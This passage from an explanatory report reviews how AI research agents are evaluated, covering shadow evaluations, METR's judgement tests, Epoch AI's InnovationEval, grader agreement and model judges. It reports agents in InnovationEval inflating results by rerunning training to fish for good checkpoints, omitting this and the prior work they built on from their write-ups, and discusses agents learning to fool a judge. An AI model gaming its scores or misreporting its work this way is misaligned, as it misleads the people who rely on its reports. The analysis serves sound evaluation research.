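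The choice of papers limits the conclusion more. Kirgis and colleagues picked two that they thought represented top-conference empirical work. They concede that agents might do better on incremental questions, and that nobody knows how much progress at AI companies depends on open-ended research. Conferences and companies also value different results. The finding that changing the weights is no better than activation steering makes a dull paper, but it could save an engineer choosing between them a month of work. The TabPFN brief left especially little room for negative results, since it presupposed that a detector of the required kind was possible. Because the original paper was unpublished, outsiders couldn't check whether the research behind it had produced one.

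The agents had six days, whereas the original researchers had months and used far more GPU time. Kirgis and colleagues answer that they set only one question from each paper and sized the computing budget on the original researchers' advice. They also point out that the agents left much of their budget unspent, and that the reviewers complained about the choice of experiments rather than the number. These are good reasons to doubt that a seventh day would have helped. But nobody gave a skilled researcher the same brief for six days, and she might well have failed to write an acceptable paper too. The trial measures agents against a publication standard, so we can't infer from it how far they are behind people working under the same conditions.

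Eight of the twelve collaborators had said that a better scaffold might rescue a failed run, and three more were sure that it would. A reader's comment under the AI as Normal Technology essay similarly suggests that budgeting time, calling in critics and deciding when work is good enough may depend on the scaffold as much as on the model. A fault in OpenClaw forced 14 resets in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because the two papers had similar flaws despite the difference in resets. The TabPFN run did get the lower mark, but the two runs had different questions and graders, so this is very weak evidence that the resets mattered. Lost context could also partly explain why the agents forgot their instructions.

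Their better argument is that a different model and scaffold, in the Codex run, also produced small experiments and no new idea, though they had spent less effort tuning that scaffold. They also asked Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, to improve the OpenClaw set-up after the rehearsals, and its changes did not address the main problems. OpenClaw had also been good enough for an older Claude model to publish an iPhone app. The scaffold probably explains some of the forgotten instructions and wasted money, but it less convincingly explains why an agent would conclude from six failed attempts that something is impossible.

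It seems that two leading models of mid-2026, working alone for up to six days, could do the engineering for a research project but could not turn it into research that experts valued. This leaves open what they can do with a supervisor. Africa could have told the Personas agent on the first day that its traits looked arbitrary, and Anthropic's staff, who mostly use models as assistants, can give that kind of advice at any point.

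The finding may also soon be out of date. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They plan to run more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, and to repeat such evaluations regularly. Turning on reasoning after the rehearsals improved the literature reviews and the writing in the main runs, and a single new version of Claude Opus made a large difference on RE-Bench. But the agents' judgement remained poor after the changes in reasoning effort and model.

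There is little later evidence. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five papers by autonomous research agents, which received 20 reviews from two AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder. On a five-point scale, the two models' average marks were 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty and 2.3 and 2.0 for clarity. Gemini 4 Argon thought all five papers were good enough for a workshop, but neither model clearly recommended any for a main conference. This pattern resembles the one Africa and Nguyen described, in which the work is careful but hard to read and adds little. However, no human expert graded these papers, and Evans found that AI evaluators agree only weakly with scientists.

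## Tests of research judgement

A shadow evaluation takes an agent six days and its graders several more, and the people who ran it can still disagree about whether the agent lacked ideas or abandoned good ones too early. An evaluator who mainly wants to know about an agent's decisions could test them separately. Suppose a team has already solved the diagnosis task after testing four possible explanations. The evaluator shows an agent the team's early results, tells it there is only enough compute for one large run, and asks which explanation it would test. The agent answers in minutes, and the evaluator already knows which run would have settled the question.

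Research judgement here means the ability to choose what is worth doing and to recognise good work when feedback is slow or unclear. An agent needs less of it to speed up a kernel, because it can try twenty versions in an afternoon and keep the fastest.

### Why test judgement on its own

Reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives choosing a new research direction as an example. If judgement improves more slowly than coding for this reason, a test that combines the two could show steady progress even while judgement did not improve. The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

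Companies' records of their own agents are limited evidence about research judgement. OpenAI sorted its coding agents' work into six phases of research, from choosing directions to communicating findings. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that researchers used agents more across these phases between January and August 2026, but that high-level planning remained rare. This may be because agents plan badly or because researchers prefer to do the planning themselves. Bad planning is probably at least part of the reason, since TechRadar's account of OpenAI's later update lists research judgement and experiment planning among the things agents still struggle with.

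However, separate tests don't measure whether an agent would notice a decision on its own, because the evaluator points it out, for example by asking which of four explanations to test. An agent can therefore do well on isolated decisions and still run a project badly. The TabPFN agent never restarted its project, but it might well have chosen to if someone had shown it a summary on the second day and asked whether to start again.

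### Designing evaluations for METR

Kinniment and colleagues included two tests of judgement in METR's update of 20 November 2026, alongside the new time-horizon results. In one, a model designs a new AI evaluation, and METR's researchers score the design.

Designing tests is a real part of AI research, since developers need them to find out whether a change to a model has worked. Feedback on a design is slow. A clear, feasible design can turn out to be useless because every current model passes the test, or because models can score well by remembering published answers. A good designer has to foresee such problems before anyone spends weeks building the test.

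Newsroom America reports that METR's employees did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These statements can both be true if the bar is lower than usefulness. For example, a design might be good enough to discuss at a meeting but not good enough to build.

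The rating is more informative about progress than the count of useful designs, which, like a merge rate, can stay the same while the work improves. Going from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in a year is a substantial improvement. But the grades are words rather than numbers, so we can't tell how large a step remains between a borderline design and one METR would use.

Finding no useful designs is also stronger evidence the more designs METR's staff read, but the press accounts don't give that number. If they read ten, a model that produces a useful design a quarter of the time would still have a 6% chance of producing none (0.75¹⁰). If they read a hundred, a true rate above about 3% would be unlikely.

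METR's staff can judge well whether a design would be useful to METR because they know which tests the organisation has tried and what it has the resources to run. A model lacks most of this information unless someone provides it, and so does a researcher at another institution. If METR's staff would also reject nearly all designs from experienced outsiders, the models' failure is better evidence of missing context than of poor judgement. A blind comparison with outsiders' designs would help distinguish between these explanations.

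The graders' shared tastes could also affect the results. METR has spent years building tasks with human time estimates, so its staff may favour designs that fit this approach. A company that trains models might prefer a crude test that catches a common fault every week to a careful one that takes six months to build. Using graders from several organisations could show how much the results depend on METR's preferences. But if the question is whether AI could take over work at METR, METR's preferences are the right standard.

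### Scoring philosophical arguments

In METR's other judgement task, models score philosophical arguments. Unlike designing an evaluation, this only requires a model to recognise good work, not produce it. Newsroom America reports that models performed worse than humans, but doesn't give the size of the gap.

Philosophy has no answer key, so one common way to score a judge is to compare its ratings with the average of several experts' ratings. When the judge is one of those experts, the evaluator should leave her own rating out of the average, because including it makes her look more accurate than she is. Suppose three experts give an argument an average of 6 out of 10 and a fourth gives it 2. The fourth expert is four points from the average of the other three, but only three from the average of all four, which is 5. Comparing both experts and a model with the full average would put the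 model at a disadvantage, since that average includes the experts' ratings but not the model's.

Grading philosophical arguments can test research judgement because some of the same errors occur in philosophy and in work on language models. A reader could spot the "proof by example" in the TabPFN paper without running an experiment or knowing much about tabular data. Philosophical arguments also suit such a test because nobody can settle them by running code, and a developer can't easily write a program that rewards good ratings.

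Other research decisions depend on knowledge that philosophy doesn't test. Deciding whether a small experiment will still work on a larger model takes experience of how training goes wrong and a sense of what each run costs. Someone can be excellent at finding flaws in an argument about free will without knowing which of two training methods to fund. Philosophers also disagree about substantive questions, so a model could score badly partly because it favours different premises from the people it is compared with.

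A judge can also be better at criticism than at scoring, as the AI referees showed by mixing serious complaints with trivial ones. Even a judge who finds every flaw in two arguments must weigh those flaws to decide which argument is better. METR's task seems to test mainly the ability to weigh flaws, which an agent would need to decide which of its own ideas to keep.

### InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval is closer to AI research but doesn't isolate judgement as well. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) says the early answer from the test is "No". Owen and Bye (2026) describe the test in a shorter article with the same title.

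In one test, an agent has to invent a technique for post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The agent must come up with an idea, implement it, analyse the results and keep going until it succeeds or gives up. The technique has to beat a strong existing baseline, and Epoch AI compares the improvement with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

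The first two agents ran on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which was trained on the SDPO paper. The agents had no internet access, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one GPU for 125 days. As in RE-Bench, the score is scaled between the baseline, at 0%, and a reference result, here SDPO's, at 100%.

Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain when Owen and Bye compared results at similar training times and counted only the improvement that came from the technique. The more generous figure of 35% includes improvement from other sources and does not account for the method making training much slower. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all.

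The score measures value but not novelty, so the researchers also read the agents' write-ups and the records of their reasoning. Sol's small gain seems to have come from existing methods. Both write-ups described their techniques in detail but barely mentioned earlier work, even where the model's reasoning showed that it had started from that work.

Both agents also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. Training is partly random, so even a useless technique sometimes scores well. If its scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. If SDPO's gain were six points, that would look like a quarter of it. Both agents recognised the effect, according to their records, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of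 the model during training). Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out.

By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no reward hacking in the shadow evaluations. One possible reason is that InnovationEval gives the agent a number to beat. The shadow evaluations had no score to inflate, although an agent could still have made up impressive findings for its paper.

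### Having the idea and making it work

If an agent fails to invent something, it may have had no good ideas, or had one and failed to make it work. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of finding a good idea and a 30% chance of making it work once it has one. Its chance of success is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. If someone supplies a good idea, this rises to 30%, so the agent would still usually fail.

Owen and Bye tested this with newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and, in a separate experiment, by giving Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these agents matched the original result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It did not acknowledge that it was reconstructing SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for the method's name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and abandoned it after several negative experiments.

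Owen and Bye conclude that agents are still held back by carrying out ideas as well as by having them. An agent with excellent taste could therefore get a low score on InnovationEval, which is a reason for caution about using it as a test of judgement. But the case of Fable 5.1 shows how hard it is to separate judgement from execution. When an experiment fails, either the idea is bad or the implementation has a mistake. Published results showed that SDPO worked, so a model that remembered the paper had good reason to suspect its own implementation. Giving up was arguably a failure of judgement about evidence, much like the early rejections in the shadow evaluations.

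The standard of comparison is also demanding, because researchers publish the methods that worked and Epoch AI chose one of these. If only one serious attempt in five leads to a gain as large as SDPO's, a skilled person with the same brief and 3,000 GPU-hours would usually fall short too. The result is still good evidence that these agents could not produce such a discovery on demand, but it rests on a single example. Epoch AI plans to expand and repeat the test.

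### Why other tests look more favourable

*Scientist World* (2026) reports much better results for invention. It has 1,000 research environments based on published work, and the main comparison uses ten that need relatively little computing. In "innovate" mode, a model has to design a method without seeing the source code. Agents beat a reproduction of the original paper's method in 74% of these attempts. When they started from that method and tried to improve it, they beat the reproduction in 84% of attempts.

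These figures measure something different from Owen and Bye's 15%. A win rate counts a tiny improvement the same as a large one, and small gains can come from luck. If an agent tries five methods that are as good as the paper's and reports the best result, it will beat a single run of the paper's method five times out of six. When experiments take little time or compute, an agent can also test more ideas, so it needs less judgement about which ones to try.

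The win rates don't show that the winning methods were new, either. *Beyond Final Scores* checked 252 solutions for novelty, taking the best of three for each model and task. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted them into eight categories, and after people reviewed the results, only three solutions (1.2%) still counted as novel. The agents mostly combined established techniques. Those tasks rewarded high scores, so the agents had little reason to be original, but the agents in InnovationEval also relied on existing techniques, even though they were explicitly asked for a novel one.

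*Scientist World* treats improvement and invention as related but distinct abilities because models rank differently in the two modes. With only ten environments, however, models with similar scores could change ranks by chance. The paper also finds that computing hours and the number of steps an agent took explained almost none of the variation in scores. This could be because the choice of idea mattered more than the effort spent on it, or because the outcomes were largely luck.

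None of these tests lets an agent choose its own question. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a study that gave agents more freedom. People chose broad themes such as post-training, and 936 agents chose their own hypotheses within them and published 936 studies in 12 weeks. In a blind comparison with recent human preprints (papers not yet published in a journal), the agents' work scored higher on rigour and clarity but lower on novelty and significance. About 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers.

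The agents tended to study small models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. This could reflect poor taste, but small models are also the sensible choice on a small computing budget. The human papers had probably also been through more selection, because people often drop a dull project before writing it up, while the agents published about one study each. But deciding what to drop is part of research judgement, so it would be wrong to correct for this difference entirely.

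### What the tests can say about AI research

| Test | What the agent produces | What it mainly tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation design | A plan for a new evaluation | Choosing something worth building | Building it and learning from the results |
| METR's argument scoring | Ratings of arguments | Recognising good reasoning | Having ideas, running experiments and technical knowledge |
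| InnovationEval | A training technique and a write-up | Invention and implementation together | Choosing the question |
| InnovationEval with the paper supplied | A version of a known technique | Implementation | Having the idea |
| *Scientist World* in innovate mode | A method that a program can score | Invention with cheaper experiments | Choosing the question |

Even together, these tests cover a small part of an AI researcher's job. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, named after an American database of occupations, lists over sixty tasks in six categories and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. A test of designing evaluations gives direct evidence about one kind of research work, but a test of scoring philosophy is evidence about AI research only if the same ability matters there.

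An evaluator could check whether skill at judging philosophical arguments predicts research judgement by testing many models on both philosophical arguments and real research decisions. A simple correlation would not be enough, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so scores on unrelated tasks can rise together. It would be more useful to compare models with similar coding ability and see whether those that judge arguments better also choose better experiments. If they don't, the philosophy task would be a poor guide to which models can run a research project, though it could still be a good test of reasoning.

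## Grading work that has no single right answer

Suppose an agent working on the diagnosis task reports that the learning rate caused the problem, and two experienced researchers grade the report. One accepts it and the other rejects it. They may have read the task differently, since "find out why" could mean finding a fix or explaining the mechanism. They may agree about the task but have different standards, with one wanting every run repeated three times and the other accepting a single run. Or one may have made a mistake, such as overlooking that the agent also changed the batch size between the two runs it compared.

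When two graders disagree, an evaluator can often find out why by showing each grader the other's comments. A grader who missed a detail, such as a change in batch size, will probably revise the grade, and the person who set the task can correct a misreading. If the graders still disagree after that, they probably have different standards.

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, for grading a piece of work. It helps most when graders would otherwise interpret the task differently, because it can specify, for example, that a fix without an explanation doesn't count. It can also prevent some mistakes by including a check that only one setting changed between runs. But a rubric can't show whose standard is right. If it requires three repeats, graders will agree more often because the rubric's author has already decided how many repeats are enough.

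### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement can make graders look more consistent than they are. Suppose two reviewers judge 20 papers:

| | Reviewer B accepts | Reviewer B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A accepts | 4 | 3 |
| Reviewer A rejects | 3 | 10 |

They agree on 14 papers, or 70%. But each of them rejects 13 of the 20, so they would often agree even if they never read the papers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

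$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if the reviewers kept their acceptance rates but chose papers at random. Each accepts 35%, so they would both accept 0.35² = 12.25% of the papers and both reject 0.65² = 42.25%, which makes $p_e$ 54.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or about 0.34. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

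NeurIPS, the conference whose review form Kirgis and colleagues used, has twice measured how consistent its decisions are. In 2014 its program chairs sent about 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees, as described in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the two committees disagreed on 23% of them, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). Random decisions at the same acceptance rates would have produced 35% disagreement, so kappa was about 0.34, the same as in the invented example. Kappa for the 2014 experiment was about 0.31.

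The 2021 value may be slightly too high, because authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the first reviews, and these withdrawals count as agreement. Without those papers, kappa would also be about 0.31. Either way, each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The committees agreed much less about which papers were outstanding. One committee in each pair chose 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, with three in common. Raw agreement was above 90% because both committees left out nearly all the papers, but kappa was only about 0.08. Graders can therefore judge whether an agent's paper is acceptable more reliably than whether it is exceptional, although exceptional papers matter more for predicting how much AI could speed up research.

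The 2021 chairs, Beygelzimer and colleagues, also asked senior reviewers about the 203 papers on which the committees had disagreed, after letting them read the other committee's reviews. They got answers about only 99 of the papers. In 48% of the answers, the respondent called the paper borderline. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. This suggests that differing standards caused more of the disagreement than mistakes did. However, some committees had missed an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work, and people don't like to admit mistakes.

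More reviewers per paper would help with some of this, but unanimity within a panel is weaker evidence than it looks. For 24 of the papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions. When the chairs asked co-authors to rank their joint submissions, the co-authors disagreed about the order roughly a third of the time. The grade in a shadow evaluation could therefore depend on which original author does the grading.

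### What grading errors do to a success rate

A grader's errors usually don't cancel out over many pieces of work, because when most of the work is bad, the grader has many more chances to pass bad work than to fail good work.

Suppose 10% of an agent's products are good, and the grader passes 80% of the good ones and 15% of the bad ones. The reported success rate is 10% × 80% + 90% × 15% = 21.5%, more than twice the true rate, and nearly two thirds of the products that pass are bad.

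If $g$ is the share of good work that the grader passes, $b$ the share of bad work that it passes, and $r$ the reported rate, the true rate $\theta$ is

$$\theta = \frac{r - b}{g - b}.$$

In the example, this gives (0.215 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15) = 0.10. Epidemiologists have long used the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for AI evaluations graded by a language model.

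The direction of the error depends on how good the agent is. With this grader, the reported rate is too high when fewer than 43% of the products are good and too low when more are. Progress also looks slower than it is. If the agent's share of good products rose from 10% to 30%, the reported rate would increase from 21.5% to 34.5%, a gain of 13 points instead of 20.

An evaluator rarely knows the formula's $g$ and $b$ accurately. To estimate them, experts have to grade a sample of the same work, and good work may be scarce in that sample. If they grade 100 products and 10 are good, the evaluator has to estimate $g$ from those 10. If the model judge passes eight of them, $g$ could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 94%. Small errors in $b$ matter even more. If the judge passes 20% of bad work instead of 15%, a reported rate of 21.5% means that only 2.5% of the work is good. If it passes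 10% of bad work, the same reported rate means that about 16% is good.

In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the evaluator needs about 200 expert-graded pieces of work to get a 95% confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points. Choosing the right mix of good and bad examples reduces the number somewhat. Getting that many expert grades is feasible for short answers, but few evaluators could get experts to review 200 research papers.

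The grader's error rates can also differ between agents. Suppose a new agent does no better research than the old one but writes more convincingly, so the grader passes 25% of its bad work. The reported rate rises to 30.5%. If the evaluator applies the correction worked out for the old agent, the new one appears to do good work 24% of the time, although the true figure is still 10%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in practice with exam questions that have known answers. Fiedler measured $g - b$, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. In mathematics, one model judge scored 0.64 on one model's answers and 0.67 on another's. In biology, the same judge scored 0.18 and 0.53. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models made the better one appear worse, with high confidence. Measuring the error rates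 separately for each model avoids this, but then experts have to grade new work every time a model comes out.

Open-ended research poses a more basic problem for Lee and colleagues, who assume that people agree on which answers are correct or have a rule for settling disagreements. If agreement between two expert committees has a kappa of 0.34, $g$ and $b$ depend on which committee's verdicts the evaluator treats as correct.

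### Blind peer review of AI-written papers

An evaluator who submits an agent's paper to a conference gets experienced graders and an established standard. If the reviewers don't know which papers an AI wrote, they can't mark those papers down for it.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account of the main case from 2025, in which Sakana submitted three AI-generated papers to a workshop. The organisers agreed to the experiment and told reviewers that some of the 43 papers came from an AI, but not which ones. One of the three got scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45%. The organisers said they would probably have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it, as had been planned. The team thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

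The workshop accepted about 70% of its submissions. Three papers of typical quality would get one acceptance or none about 22% of the time, so one acceptance out of three doesn't show that the AI papers were worse than the average submission. It also doesn't show what the system usually produces, because people had picked the most promising ideas and drafts at every stage. The accepted paper reported a negative result, which the workshop had specifically asked for and the TabPFN brief had not.

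Inconsistent reviewing also makes it easy to get an occasional acceptance. At NeurIPS in 2021, a paper rejected by one of two committees had a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. Someone who submitted ten such papers would have about an 80% chance of at least one acceptance. Many of the rejected papers were borderline, so a bad paper would do worse. Evaluators should still announce in advance how many papers they will submit and report what happens to all of them.

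An evaluator learns more from separate scores for different qualities than from an accept or reject decision. For instance, the papers by the 936 research agents scored higher than human preprints on rigour but not on novelty, a difference that a single verdict would have hidden.

### Rubrics and checklists

*PaperBench*, an OpenAI benchmark from April 2025, has the most detailed rubrics of any test described here. Its results are out of date, but its method is still useful. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, without the original code. They wrote each paper's rubric with one of its authors, which took several weeks per rubric and produced 8,316 criteria in total.

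Each rubric is a tree with pass-or-fail criteria at the bottom, each small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. The score for each group of criteria is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the score at the top of the tree is the score for the whole attempt.

A rubric of this kind for the diagnosis task might look like this:

| Part of the rubric | Weight | Agent's score |
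|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the failure at both model sizes | 1 | 100% |
| Tests the learning rate and the training data as causes | 2 | 50% |
| Names the true cause, corrupted data | 2 | 0% |

This agent tested the learning rate carefully but never looked at the data, so its report scores (1 × 100 + 2 × 50 + 2 × 0) / 5 = 40%. If naming the cause had a weight of 7 instead of 2, the same report would score 20%. Setting the weights therefore means deciding how much credit a careful but wrong diagnosis deserves, and graders have different standards for that kind of question.

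The person who wrote this rubric also had to know that the data were corrupted. The rubric writers for *PaperBench* knew what to look for because the results that agents had to reproduce were in the papers. When nobody knows the answer yet, a rubric can describe good practice but can't list the right findings. The agent also mustn't see the rubric, because a line about checking the training data would give the answer away. Starace and colleagues hid the *PaperBench* rubrics from the agents for a similar reason.

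A rubric can also penalise good work that the rubric's writers didn't foresee. The UK AI Security Institute ran into this problem when it asked models for laboratory instructions, such as how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink explain in *Long-Form Tasks* that a model judge gives a low score to a valid method missing from the rubric, and that experts need a long time to list every valid method.

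The institute's judge made the opposite mistake too. It rated 86% of the plans from o1-preview, then one of the best models, as feasible. Experts checked a small sample of the plans it had rated feasible and lowered the scores of more than 70% of them. They followed the same rubric, which required each plan to name the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant. The judge often accepted a generic description instead. The rubric was clear enough for the experts, so this was mostly the judge's error, but Pencharz and colleagues also wondered whether the requirement was worth having.

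Graders can instead wait until the work is done and check its claims. *Boundlessness Overtaking Benchmarks*, an essay on how researchers evaluate AI scientists, describes this approach for KOSMOS, a 2025 research system. Experts checked 102 statements from three of its reports and judged 79% of them accurate. Nobody had to predict the findings. But a report can be accurate and still worthless, and the TabPFN paper, for example, might have done fairly well on such a check.

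### Choosing the better of two

A strict reviewer and a lenient one may give the same paper very different marks but still agree on which of two papers is better. Pairwise comparison therefore asks graders only to choose the better of two pieces of work. This removes the effect of differences in strictness, but graders may still disagree because they value different things.

In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) graded literature reviews by pairwise comparison. They recruited 105 people who had written AI papers, gave them topics in their own areas, and showed them two anonymous drafts at a time. The experts chose the better draft on coverage, support for claims, structure, suggestions for future research and overall usefulness. They could also call a tie or say that both drafts were bad.

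AI systems won 208 of the 904 decisive comparisons with human drafts on overall usefulness, or 23%. To rank all the systems, Zhao and colleagues converted the choices into ratings like those that chess players have. If two drafts have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the chance that an expert prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

The human drafts had a rating of 1,669, and GPT-5.2, the best AI system tested, had 1,449. This 220-point gap means an expert would prefer GPT-5.2's draft to a human one about 22% of the time. Newer models may do better.

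A rating shows how a system compares with the others but not whether its work is any good. A team deciding whether to use an agent's diagnosis learns little from the fact that it beat four worse ones, which is why the "both bad" option matters. Pairwise comparison also needs something suitable to compare with. The shadow evaluations could have used the human paper that already existed on each question. An independent expert could have compared it with the agent's paper without knowing which was which, although the humans had spent far longer on theirs.

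### How well model judges match experts

Starace and colleagues found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade a single *PaperBench* attempt. Their model judge, which used OpenAI's o3-mini, graded one for about $66. On five partial reproductions that people had already graded, the judge got an F1 score of 0.83, where random guessing got 0.49 and a perfect judge would get 1. F1 combines how many of the criteria the judge passed were also passed by the experts with how many of the experts' passes the judge found. Using o1, a larger model, raised the score to 0.84 and the cost to $830.

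These accuracy figures describe single criteria. Averaging over hundreds of criteria removes most of the random error in a score but doesn't remove bias. If an agent meets 20% of the criteria and the judge is wrong 17% of the time on both met and unmet criteria, the reported score will be about 30%, however many criteria there are.

In *DeepResearch Arena*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025) went further and used models for almost every step. They transcribed more than 200 academic seminars and had models turn the ideas in them into over 10,000 open-ended research tasks. For each task they graded, a model wrote a weighted checklist and then scored the answers against it. To save money, they used only the 100 tasks that another model had ranked highest. The paper therefore shows that models can produce open-ended tasks cheaply, but it doesn't test model grading on the full set.

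The automatic scores ranked answers in much the same order as three human graders, with a rank correlation of 0.81 for the checklists (1 would be an identical order). But the grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the eight models being tested, and it came second on the English tasks. This may reflect its real ability, but a grader from outside the test would have been more convincing. A second score measures how well a report covers the main points of the web pages it cites, so failing to cite an important paper doesn't lower that score.

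Judges do better when the differences between pieces of work are large. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared reviews by three models with the human reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another leading conference. All three models gave accepted papers higher marks than rejected ones. None of the models' marks distinguished papers chosen for talks from other accepted papers, though the human reviewers' marks did. This may be less of a failure than it seems, because human committees can barely agree on which papers deserve a talk, and the choice of talks depends partly on those same human marks.

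Agreement between model judges and experts also depends on what they are judging. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), experts and a model judge each chose between pairs of research proposals. They agreed 77% of the time on likely impact and 72% on originality. If each option wins about half the time, 72% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. *ScholarPeer* (2026) reports 88% agreement and a kappa of 0.76, but its judge compared peer reviews, not research. For literature reviews, Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.47 between how ordinary model judges and experts ranked the systems. The judges did worst on structure and research suggestions, where it helps to know the field. Giving them examples of the experts' choices raised the correlation to 0.79, about as high as the consistency between experts.

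A model judge can't agree with experts very often if the experts disagree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), people with graduate training in computer science or AI compared pairs of AI-written research reports. Two people agreed with each other 58% of the time, and the model judge agreed with a given person 68% of the time. Suppose each person has a 70% chance of picking the report that most such people would prefer. Two people would then agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, which matches the observed rate, and a judge that always picked the majority's preference would agree with each person 70% of the time. On this assumption, the model judge's agreement was close to the highest possible. But the comparison used only ten pairs of reports, and the majority may not prefer the better report.

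Judges with the same overall accuracy can also make very different mistakes. Yamada and colleagues tested their automated reviewer on papers submitted to ICLR 2025 and compared it with the human committees at NeurIPS 2021. The last row of the table shows the result of the earlier formula for an agent that does good work 10% of the time, assuming the conference's decisions are correct.

| | Human committee | Automated reviewer |
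|---|---|---|
| Accepts a paper that the conference accepted | 48% | 83% |
| Accepts a paper that the conference rejected | 17% | 52% |
| Average accuracy on the two groups | 66% | 66% |
| Reported success rate if 10% of the work is good | 20% | 55% |

Yamada and colleagues describe the automated reviewer as performing on a par with humans. It matches them on average accuracy but accepts about half of the papers the conference rejected. Without correction, its decisions would make this agent's success rate look almost three times as high as a human committee's decisions would. Yamada and colleagues also used the automated reviewer to show that newer models write better papers. This is probably true, but if newer models' bad papers are also more persuasive, the improvement is smaller than it looks.

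### Agents that learn to please a judge

Developers can use a judge to improve an agent as well as to test it. Zhao and colleagues offer their adjusted judge as a training signal for systems that write literature reviews. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes an earlier system, CycleResearcher, which trains a model that generates research together with an automated reviewer. In *Paper Pilot* itself, AI reviewers can recommend changes, but a person decides whether to approve a paper.

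Even without training, an agent can write many drafts and submit the one that the grader scores highest. Suppose the grader passes 80% of good work and 15% of bad work, and 10% of the agent's drafts are good. If the agent writes 20 independent drafts, there is a 99% chance that at least one will pass. A draft that passes has only a 37% chance of being good. Submitting a passing draft is therefore much better than submitting one at random, but an evaluator who uses the same grader will report a success rate of 99%.

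Training can widen the gap because it rewards anything that raises the pass rate. The agent might learn to do better research, or it might learn which phrases, caveats and figures make the judge overlook weak experiments. Misleading the judge may be easier, and it changes the judge's error rates, so any correction the evaluator worked out beforehand will be wrong. Agents already exploit loopholes in automatic tests, and a judge that reads prose gives them more ways to do it.

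It is less clear how far this has happened with research papers. The agents in the shadow evaluations responded to AI criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they were only revising their papers. An agent trained on thousands of verdicts from one judge would have far more chances to learn what earns a good verdict. Starace and colleagues suggested testing judges with submissions designed to fool them. Evaluators can also use a separate judge for the final test, which helps as long as the two judges don't miss the same flaws.

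### If a judge were good enough

If someone built a judge that could reliably recognise good research for 66 dollars a paper, the diagnosis task would still be long, open-ended and ambiguous for the agent, but it would no longer be hard to grade. Developers could use the judge's scores as a reward, and agents would probably start to improve at the task, as they have at other automatically scored tasks.

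It is hard to believe both that AI will be slow to learn research judgement because nobody can easily verify it, and that model judges can already grade research about as well as experts. If model judges can grade open-ended research that well, difficulty of verification won't hold AI back for long. If agents keep improving at clean tasks but not at research, that would be some evidence that the available judges miss much of what makes research good.

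Evaluators can partly escape the circle because they need far fewer verdicts than developers need for training. If an expert takes 20 hours to grade a paper and charges 50 dollars an hour, 200 verdicts cost 200,000 dollars, which a large evaluation could afford. A million verdicts for training would cost a billion dollars, which may be too expensive.

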